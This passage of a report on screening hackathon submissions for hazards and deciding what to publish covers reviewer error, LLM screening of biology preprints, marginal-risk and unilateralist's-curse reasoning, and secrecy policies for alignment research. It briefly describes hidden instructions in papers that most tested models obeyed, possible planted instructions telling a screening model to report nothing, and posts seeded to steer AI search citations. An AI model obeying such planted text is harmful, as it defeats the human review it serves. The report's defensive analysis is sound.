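| Two independent reviewers, either can flag | 22.9 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must flag | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Two reviewers with the same blind spot, either can flag | 22.1 | 4 | 1 |

If a first reading takes ten minutes and an expert review takes an hour, screening takes about 30 hours of volunteer and expert time with one volunteer and about 56 with two. The extra 26 hours catch 0.8 more hazards on average, which may be worthwhile at a biosecurity event but not at one on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Experts can also miss hazards. If they wrongly cleared a tenth of those sent to them, screening with one volunteer would miss about 0.4 more.

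In the last row, the reviewers are not independent. Suppose both recognise four of the five hazards every time and neither recognises the fifth, perhaps because it is a cybersecurity problem and both are biologists. Each still catches 80%, so their individual records look the same as before, but together they miss as much as one of them would alone. The second reviewer adds only false alarms. Real pairs will usually fall between the second row and the last.

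Two reviewers can miss the same problem because they have similar training or because they both read the report and skip the code. They may also consult the same AI model, in which case their reviews may not be independent. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ICML, another machine learning conference, 506 people who had agreed not to use AI used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The method caught only careless users, so the true figure was probably higher.

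Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. For *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, a 2026 literature review about student evaluations of teaching, two language models selected papers separately and a person then resolved their disagreements. The review cautions that agreement between the models mainly shows consistency. A person who looks only at disagreements will never see a mistake that both models made. Organisers can make shared mistakes less likely by pairing people from different fields and having one start with the report and the other with the repository. They could also plant a few invented hazardous submissions to measure what share of them reviewers catch.

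### Screening by machine

Software can read thousands of submissions cheaply. The largest test of misuse screening in the evidence so far is *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which examined bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before journal review.

The team collected 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers (4.5%). GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from the usual categories of worrying dual-use research, three concerned pathogens with pandemic potential, and the team devised the other five to detect operational detail. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different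 order each time. The team flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on any criterion.

The 23% rate doesn't apply to biology preprints as a whole, because the keyword search had already picked out the likeliest candidates. If the same rate held for all 2,361, flagged papers would make up about 1% of the full collection. Flagged papers aren't necessarily dangerous, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that they are. One investigated how a bat coronavirus infects human cells, which is ordinary public health research. Because meeting any one of the 17 criteria is enough, harmless papers have many chances to be flagged, just as they do when either of two reviewers can flag a paper.

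The model could tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones, at least in easy cases. It gave an average score of 0.02 to 500 random papers that the keyword search had rejected, and 0.001 to 500 random papers from a server outside biology. Reviewers need help with harder cases than these.

Agreement between the three runs was uneven. Sharma and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's values ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the criteria, and only eight of 17 reached 0.67, one of them by rounding. The two lowest were for routes to obtaining a dangerous agent and for details relevant to turning it into a weapon, which are close to the questions about steps that a hazard reviewer most needs to answer.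 Those categories were new and untested, and abstracts seldom contain such detail, so the model may do better on full papers. Sharma and colleagues haven't tested this because they used only titles and abstracts, and they acknowledge that methods, supplements and code usually hold the detail that matters most.

A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. The same cut-off would presumably flag far fewer papers with gpt-oss-120b than with GPT-4.1. Without a large check by human experts, nobody knows which model is more accurate, how many of the 232 flags were right or how many hazards the search missed. The study therefore doesn't provide any of the error rates used in the invented example.

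Results from similar tasks are mixed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) compared language models with people choosing papers for literature reviews, which is a simpler judgement. Agreement on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.558 for one review and 0.709 for another. Earlier research summarised in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) suggests that models reduce the workload but depend heavily on how clearly people write the criteria, and do not yet justify replacing people. In the closest test to hazard review, *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026), models proposed harmful uses for the outputs of 51 language-technology papers and then judged the proposals. The results depended heavily on which model did the judging.

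Organisers also can't rely on a model's own confidence ratings to identify unclear submissions, because a model that is confident about everything will put nothing in the "unclear" group. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared the scores that open-weight models and human reviewers gave to papers. The correlation was only 0.15, yet the models rated their own confidence at 8 to 9 out of 10.

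The safest use for now is to let a model move submissions up the queue or flag them, but never to clear a submission. Sharma and colleagues similarly propose that software help committees decide what their experts should read first. Organisers would still need to guard against hidden instructions in a submission that tell the model there is nothing to report. The ICML chairs hid instructions in papers to detect AI-written reviews, and most of the models they tried followed such instructions more than 80% of the time. Sending a hazardous file to an outside AI service also gives another organisation a copy, so organisers need a model that runs on their own computers or a contract under which the provider keeps nothing. NeurIPS obtained such a promise from the company that supplied its detector.

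### AI-written submissions and reviewers' time

AI has made reports quicker to write but not quicker to check. At NeurIPS, the share of position papers that a detector flagged as at least half AI-written rose from 28.5% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026. The chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of the total, and asked for evidence about the 123 others. Their main complaint was that authors who submit AI-written text leave reviewers to verify it. The detector can make mistakes, particularly on short passages, but the rise is too large for these to explain.

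Reviewers already had little time to spare. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), citing reporting in *Nature*, says that unpaid reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 had two weeks to read five papers each. Reviewers for the AIxBio Hackathon averaged about five reviews each. Working out whether a polished report means anything leaves them less time to look through repositories.

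The greater problem for hazard review is that a team may not know what its submission contains. If an AI agent wrote the code and collected the data over a weekend, a team that never checked the files may honestly declare that none are dangerous. Many hackathons reasonably allow AI tools, and rejecting work because software detected AI in the prose would not help with this problem. Asking the team to explain what each part of the repository does would be more useful.

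*ritsec 2026*, written by the organiser of a security competition, describes a similar check. The organisers asked teams how they had solved the challenges, and the challenge writers could fairly easily tell when a team had put no thought into its answer. Many of the written explanations were obviously AI-generated. An event could hold a ten-minute call with each of the 13 or 14 teams that one volunteer flags in the example, which would take a little over two hours. A team that cannot explain its own files should not publish them until somebody has read them.

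Giving the extra work to AI reviewers could create a new bias. In a simulation for *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers and marked down human-written papers that included critical statements about subjects such as risk. If organisers let such a model help choose the winners, a team might lose marks for writing frankly about how others could misuse its work.

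## Weighing whether a finding should be published

After screening, the expert reviewer is left with a few submissions that could help some people cause harm and help others prevent it. For each, the reviewer has to estimate who would gain from publication and how much more they could do with the finding than without it, while allowing for the chance that the estimate is wrong.

### What attackers and defenders would gain

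*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing research would help people misuse it more than it would help others stop them. Publication gives attackers little if they could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. If they couldn't, the reviewer has to ask whether they could use it, which depends on whether they read research at all and how much else they would need. Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too, as when the design of a detector shows what it would miss.

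Publication most helps attackers of intermediate ability, because the most capable would have found the knowledge on their own and the least capable can't apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what a team releases. A new insight mainly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it, while code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. The reviewer should therefore consider each item on a team's list separately. For example, the success rate of a set of jailbreak prompts is of little use to an attacker, but anyone who can copy and paste could use the prompts.

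Publication can help defenders by alerting them to a problem or giving them ideas for solving it. The alert helps little if they already know about the problem. The reviewer also has to ask whether a solution exists and how quickly it could reach everyone at risk. The owner of a website can repair it for all its users at once, but locks have to be changed building by building. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and wrote that giving up master keys was the only simple measure that would fully prevent this. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people routinely publish flaws.

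Some knowledge has almost no defensive use. Shevlane and Dafoe point out, for example, that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so their analysis doesn't settle whether to publish. A reviewer might reasonably approve a very useful result that helps attackers slightly more than defenders, but that gets harder to justify as the possible harm grows.

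### Why software security may be a poor guide

People who find a flaw in software usually tell the vendor first and the public later. This generally works because the vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Somebody else would probably have found the same flaw soon anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed the habit of disclosure from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held. They were writing after OpenAI delayed the release of the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. After that 2019 decision, two master's students at Brown University copied the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several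 months with the month or so that is common before software flaws are disclosed. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could study the threat and learn to detect it. The team defended publishing it by arguing that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves.

AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that few would want to give up. Detecting fakes is only a partial answer. The Grover team found that after a detector had filtered articles generated by their model, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Catching fake voices might mean monitoring private calls and raising false alarms about genuine ones. Shevlane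 and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, a larger fraction than in computer security.

They reached this conclusion by reasoning from examples rather than counting cases, so a newer example is a useful test. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten AI services that search the web and answer questions with citations. Almost anyone can post on many of the sites these services cite most. The team invented a concept, wrote about it on such sites, and found that eight of the ten services cited the posts within seven days. For $14, a marketing firm placed 13 posts about another invented topic, and one service cited the firm's material within an hour.

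As Shevlane and Dafoe would expect, this weakness has no simple patch. It doesn't come from a coding error, and a service that stopped citing open sites would lose useful sources. But two other parts of their analysis favour publication. Firms already sell this kind of influence, so people who wanted it did not need the paper. Each search company also decides which sites to cite, so a handful of companies could reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues told the affected parties and published. They don't claim that anyone can steer any answer this way, and an invented concept is an easy test because no other pages compete with it.

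The general warning therefore holds up, but "AI" is too broad a category to apply it to. Reviewers can more usefully ask who would have to change their behaviour for a defence to work. For example, federal agencies can change how they collect public comments, but nobody controls how people recognise a voice.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise reviewers to judge the line of research as well as the paper. Some people argued that GPT-2 was harmless because nobody could direct what it wrote, but later models had already begun to remove that limitation. Quickly built prototypes usually work poorly, so poor performance is a weak reason to clear one for publication.

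### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing information and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduces a six-step test of marginal risk for AI models whose weights anyone can download. The steps also suit smaller releases.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
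2. Describe the risk that exists without the release.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what the release would add.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left steps incomplete. They stress that the studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, but were not necessarily wrong.

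In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had used similar tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved greatly since then, so a reviewer should reassess this case before relying on their conclusion.

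The other case was sexual images of people made without their consent. Image-editing software had long made these possible, but once an open model had been adapted to a particular person, people with no skill could use it on an ordinary laptop. Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk considerable. A reviewer who considered only whether people could already make such images would have missed the increase in how many people could do so.

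They acknowledge that the test doesn't weigh the benefits of a release or what is lost by withholding it, and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. At an event, the evidence for the fourth step will seldom exist, because nobody has had time to collect it. A reviewer who reads "no evidence of added risk" as "no added risk" will approve nearly everything. That may be tolerable if the worst likely result is a little more spam, but not if the harm would be grave and the release can't be undone.

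A deeper objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a harmful task takes 1,000 hours and 50 successive projects each cut the remaining time by 2%. A reviewer who refused only projects that saved more than 5% would approve all of them, and the task would then take about 364 hours. The test fails here because the reviewer measures each project against a level of risk that already includes the projects approved before it.

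Shevlane and Dafoe avoid this by refusing to accept "it adds only a little" or "somebody else will publish it soon" as an argument for publication. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule works only if others follow it. In the example, if one team withholds its project while the other 49 publish, the task takes about 372 hours instead of 364, and that team has nothing to show for its work. An organiser who reviews a hundred submissions can apply one rule to all of them, and so is better placed to make the rule worthwhile.

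Taken literally, the rule would also count everything a field might ever produce against a harmless paper. A workable compromise is to use what was public when the event opened as the baseline and to assess similar submissions together. A reviewer can then still give weight to material that is already easy to find, but the claim that someone else is about to publish deserves less weight. Reading notes collected by Nonlinear include the argument that delaying a hazard is usually better than disclosing it first, unless disclosure by someone else is imminent and not merely possible.

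### Whether information is what attackers lack

Both tests depend on how much a person can do with information alone. Reviewers easily assume that someone with instructions can carry them out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the related idea that help from AI would let beginners do advanced laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet.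 The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The second figure may be more useful to a reviewer of publications, because the people without AI still had the public internet, a stocked laboratory and up to 156 hours. Finding the instructions was evidently not enough for most of them. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. The AI models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not have known enough to notice.

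The trial can't rule out that AI help made a difference, because so few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight disadvantage, to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the others.

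The trial result also does not set an upper limit on what beginners could do. The researchers supplied materials and equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, but they gave participants only four hours of training in using AI and barred them from asking anyone for help. They warn against treating the result as a worst case. The newest models in the trial date from August 2025, and no comparable result for 2026 models is known.

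The trial gives reviewers a reason to worry less about a general account of laboratory work that a beginner might read. It is weak evidence about experts, who already have the practical skill and may lack only one fact. Its results don't apply to attacks carried out entirely on a computer, because a finished program does the skilled part itself.

### When many people can each decide

Even a careful reviewer's estimate may be wrong, and the unilateralist's curse makes a mistaken release more likely when many people could publish the finding. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the curse and described it with a simple model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each person wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone, and estimates the benefit with some random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of mistakenly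 thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose 25 people know of a hazardous result and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that all 25 hold back is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the chance that someone releases it is about 72%.

| People who could release it | Each wrong 5% of the time | Each wrong 1% of the time |
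|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 25 | 72% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Once a team at an event has told its mentor and shown its work to a room, 25 people could realistically be able to publish the finding. Personal caution doesn't help enough, because to bring the chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes down to 5%, each would have to be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the group's average opinion may be right, but the finding gets published if the most optimistic person thinks it should be.

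The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all 25 had the same training and would misjudge the same things, the chance of a release would be closer to 5%, but consulting more of them would also be less useful.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this is awkward when the dispute is about whether to share the information. Another is for each person to discount their own judgement by imagining that everyone else has decided against acting, and asking whether they would still go ahead. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if the benefit looks greater than about half their typical error in estimating it, and each of four people only if it looks as large as a typical error, though few people could calculate such thresholds in practice.

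The third remedy is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide, through existing rules, a majority vote or an honest guess at how a vote would go. If three people vote on a hazardous release and each is independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. Scientists have accepted such limits before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety, and they kept to the pause until a conference the following February. Hong and colleagues also left the decision to publish their trial to a group, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board assessed the risks and authorised publication, though two of the funders each had a representative on it.

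Deference also lets people block useful work. If any of 25 people can veto a release, and each wrongly objects to a good one 5% of the time, the group will block 72% of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, and it is the main point of Davis (2020), *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. If any of five reviewers can put a project on hold, the same 5% error rate would hold up about 23% of harmless projects, which is tolerable only if holds are short.

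*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further and argues that people already conform too much. It claims that a general rule of deference slows progress everywhere, and that anyone who wants to stop something should argue from the specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree. They doubt their principle would have improved history, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that the curse can be real even if past societies were so deferential that it did some good.

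The forum author accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution but thinks well-meaning individuals play a minor part in it. One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples suggests otherwise. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, narrows the disagreement by considering what happens after someone acts. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the danger. The curse matters most when no later check will catch a mistake, which Armstrong expects to be the case for rare disasters, new technologies and weakly regulated fields. Most hackathon reports can be published with one reviewer's approval,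 since readers can correct a bad one. A group should decide whether to publish a report that could contribute to mass casualties.

### The drug-discovery model of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. For a 2021 conference on emerging weapons threats organised by a Swiss government laboratory, its researchers used one of their models to design toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including the nerve agent VX and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic.

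Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, reported this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), a three-page commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They disclosed that it had worked and how easily. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, they withheld the operational detail, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The table applies the tests to their decision.

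| Test | For publishing | Against publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it anyway? | Hundreds of companies had similar software | Few people may have thought of using it this way |
| Could they use it? | Someone would still have to make and test a molecule | A skilled chemist might need only the idea |
| Could defenders act, and how fast? | Companies could train staff and restrict access | There was no single fix, and hundreds of firms would have to act |
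| What did it add to existing risk? | Chemists already knew of deadly agents | It showed that the search was quick |
| Did one person decide? | The four authors came from more than one institution, and two outside experts reviewed the text for the journal | The conference audience already knew, so each listener could have spread it |

The first row requires the hardest judgement. In a passage that Hasnain quotes in an online reading log, the four authors describe their company as one very small firm among many hundreds and ask how many of the others have even considered misuse. If most had not, the paper gave them a valuable warning, but it also gave a valuable idea to anyone with bad intentions. If most had, the paper was of little use to defenders or attackers. A reviewer who counts an idea's obscurity as a reason that publishing helps defenders can't ignore that it also helps attackers.

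Here the deciding reason to publish is the work an attacker would still have to do. The novice trial suggests how hard it can be to get from a description to a result in the lab, although it tested beginners, not chemists. Someone with a list of predicted molecules would still have to do that lab work, whereas a company that learns of the risk can restrict access to its software immediately. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) objects that the fear was unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is in effect a marginal-risk argument, and it weakens the case for alarm more than the case for publishing. It would be much less reassuring if the researchers had released the model or the list.

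The warning reached the people it was meant for. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called it a wake-up call for drug-discovery companies, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the researchers had briefed the White House science office. According to Hendrix's *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, the researchers also proposed more ethical training for students and an industry code of conduct. It is not known how many companies changed anything, and the briefings show only that officials were interested. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) still says the great majority of attention to dual use goes to biology and advanced AI.

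Publicity also made the finding sound worse than it was. The introduction to a podcast interview by Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, described the model as able to design thousands of weapons at least as toxic as VX, although the researchers had only predictions. The podcast's description could have given someone looking for a weapon more encouragement than the commentary itself.

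By these tests, the authors were probably right to publish a warning without the means to repeat the work. The same reasoning would count against a hackathon team that submitted a similar demonstration in 2026. The warning has already been published, so a second demonstration would do little to help defenders unless it came with a safeguard, and any extra technical detail would mostly help people trying to copy it.

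## Publishing alignment research that may speed up AI capabilities

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of their work also helps developers build more capable systems, and the size of this effect is called its capability externality. This can cause harm without anyone misusing the research, which could happen when a company uses a safety paper to train a better model in the course of its ordinary work. The fear is that powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it, or in a form that is harder to make safe. A single paper seldom determines whether this happens, because the outcome also depends on what other developers already know and what they do next.

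### How safety research raises capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method because nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system. It also turned erratic text generators into assistants that people would pay for, and their success drew money and talent into AI. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, remarked in a contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that people began asking whether RLHF was good on balance only once it was changing the world. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots might have found something similar anyway,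 so it is hard to say how much the research sped up AI development.

Interpretability is the more disputed example. Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways it could raise capabilities. A finding might directly improve a model, though they knew of no case where making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. A finding might also give someone else the idea for an improvement. Finally, interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development, for example by letting engineers check, without a long round of testing, whether a model has learned a concept.

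The second has happened at least once. Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. In December 2022 another group published H3, a model design partly inspired by that work, and a later design called Hyena built on it. According to the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, H3 was attractive because it needs less computation on long texts. Standard models use attention, which relates every word to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. H3's computation grows roughly with the length times its logarithm. For a text that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 words, attention needs 100 times as much computation and H3's method about 13 times as much.

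Concern about H3 helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. But someone, apparently Chan, replied to the case study that no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models, and that almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks loses its advantage as models grow. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* suggests the less reassuring explanation that interpretability may have been too far behind to be useful for anything. If so, it would start helping capabilities at about the same time as safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* claims that the study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements in models, but it counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, so a narrower definition would give fewer cases.

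Another commenter on the case study argues that interpretability is probably harmful overall even if each finding is equally useful for alignment and capabilities, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them. The commenter would rather see research aimed at a model's values than at its general workings. Someone replies that capabilities being easier to improve may imply the opposite, because one more way to improve a model adds little if developers already have many, whereas a single workable method could transform a field that has none.

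### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that worked mainly on the mathematical theory of alignment. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme response to dangerous research that Axios had yet seen.

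Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave the reasons. MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic ideas such as "optimisation", and, as Soares (2018), in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, explained, it couldn't predict what such insights would lead to. He compared two possibilities:

- **Interval arithmetic** is a way of calculating with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. It shows how large the error might be but doesn't make computers faster. If alignment theory is like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible.
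- **Probability theory** can't classify pictures of cats on its own, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. If alignment theory is like this, publishing it might speed up AI in ways nobody foresees.

Soares favoured long delays because it may take years to find out which kind of insight one has. He accepted that the danger is smaller if existing methods are already close to human-level AI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence them, but he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

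He also thought secrecy would speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and assess its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. Before the policy, MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements that involved no practical engineering.

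Some of these reasons are in tension. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers had no use for theories like logical induction, and that sharing half-formed thoughts would help few people. It is hard to see why work of so little use to outsiders would be dangerous to share with them. His answer is that an idea that is useless now could matter in ten years, but he acknowledged that other people might well find it themselves by then.

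Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research project he was most excited about, a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's methods, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most research this ambitious would fail in the open too. But if the work had been public, other people could have looked for the mistake, or at least learned which approach to avoid.

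In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI put policy, public communication and governance research ahead of technical alignment, aiming to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. Deciding what to publish therefore matters less to MIRI than it did in 2018.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, an AI safety company, set rules for who may know what in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Some of its staff came from EleutherAI, an open online research community, where they had found information hazards hard to handle because anyone could join. The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AI with general human-level abilities, not information that would merely embarrass the company.

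| Level | Who may know | How it can become more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Every project member and the company's information-hazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory | Every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Conjecture treats it as permanently released |

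Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Staff were to share secrets by word of mouth where possible. The company would immediately dismiss anyone, including its leaders, who leaked deliberately, but promised to be lenient about mistakes.

Conjecture justified the separate lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture concludes that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. But that depends on how trustworthy the staff are, which Conjecture did not measure, and at 99% each the secrets would probably be kept.

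The bigger difficulty is deciding what to protect. Three of the policy's five examples are leaks of code, a technique or a theory for training networks faster. The other two are letting outsiders know that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a published technique. In all other cases, a project is secret by default if it could conceivably lead to progress in capabilities, which could cover most interpretability research.

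Making a project secret is also much easier than publishing it. Any member can veto a release, so one mistaken objection can keep a harmless project private. Even without a veto, the outside advisers must agree. A coordinator who also runs the company may be slow to answer, and until he does, a researcher can't ask the right colleague for help.

Conjecture could fairly reply that it can release a secret later but can't take back what it has published. Staff could propose changing a project's secrecy level at any time, and the company planned to review the policy every quarter. Publishing the policy let outsiders criticise the rules even though they couldn't see the projects. Written rules also make it less awkward to keep a secret, and two organisations with similar rules can speak more freely to each other.

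A community research event can't copy much of this. Conjecture can ask staff to sign non-disclosure agreements and dismiss those who break them, but most hackathon participants leave after the weekend and have no further obligations to the organisers.

### Choosing an audience for interpretability research

Hobbhahn and Chan argue that there is no general answer to whether researchers should publish interpretability work. It depends on how much a finding helps alignment compared with capabilities. They begin with the reasons to publish: alignment probably needs many people building on each other's results, newcomers can't join a field they can't read, and authors take more care over work that strangers will criticise. They then suggest matching the audience to the finding. Researchers can:

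1. send a private document to a few trusted people;
2. post on a forum where many readers care about alignment;
3. put a paper on a public preprint server;
4. submit it to a conference, where most readers are more interested in capabilities.

A deep insight into how neural networks work should start at the first step on the list, because it could change how everyone designs or trains models. Methods for detecting what a model has learned seem less risky, and further evidence for a known finding poses very little risk. The steps aren't always separate in practice. For example, one researcher's forum post reached academics well outside its usual readership when his thread about it spread on Twitter.

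The plan requires researchers to predict the effects of their own findings, which Hobbhahn and Chan admit is hard. They also think a few papers will have most of the impact. If so, someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned almost nothing about the risk of publishing a major one. Senior researchers are best placed to recognise a major result, but the private circle usually excludes newcomers, who may need senior researchers' advice most.

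But the plan can be useful without precise predictions. A researcher can see that a new theory of neural networks is a bigger risk than one more example of a known mechanism without knowing exactly how much the theory would help a company. An author who first circulates a paper privately can still publish it a month later if trusted readers find nothing to worry about.

The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan asked for comments disagreed with one another. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large and open field. He thought researchers could reasonably ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models, but that worrying about every indirect effect was too difficult and paralysing. He also thought that choosing the right research matters more than choosing what to publish, since most work that would do harm if released is probably not worth doing. Another contributor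 expected real understanding to bring large gains in capability, and wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Soares would have liked a large community that shared its work internally, kept it from the rest of the world and promised not to use it to make AI more capable. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* makes a similar case for keeping some research private, though its main aim is to keep people aware of the trade-off.

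One respondent to Hobbhahn and Chan's post argues that interpretability doesn't need a rule of its own. On this view, a researcher in any field who strongly suspects that a result would advance capabilities has a reason to hold it back, but without a specific suspicion there is no reason to hesitate. For someone reviewing a mixed set of projects, this is simpler than ranking whole fields by danger, though it relies on authors having the right suspicions.

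### Sharing what models can do

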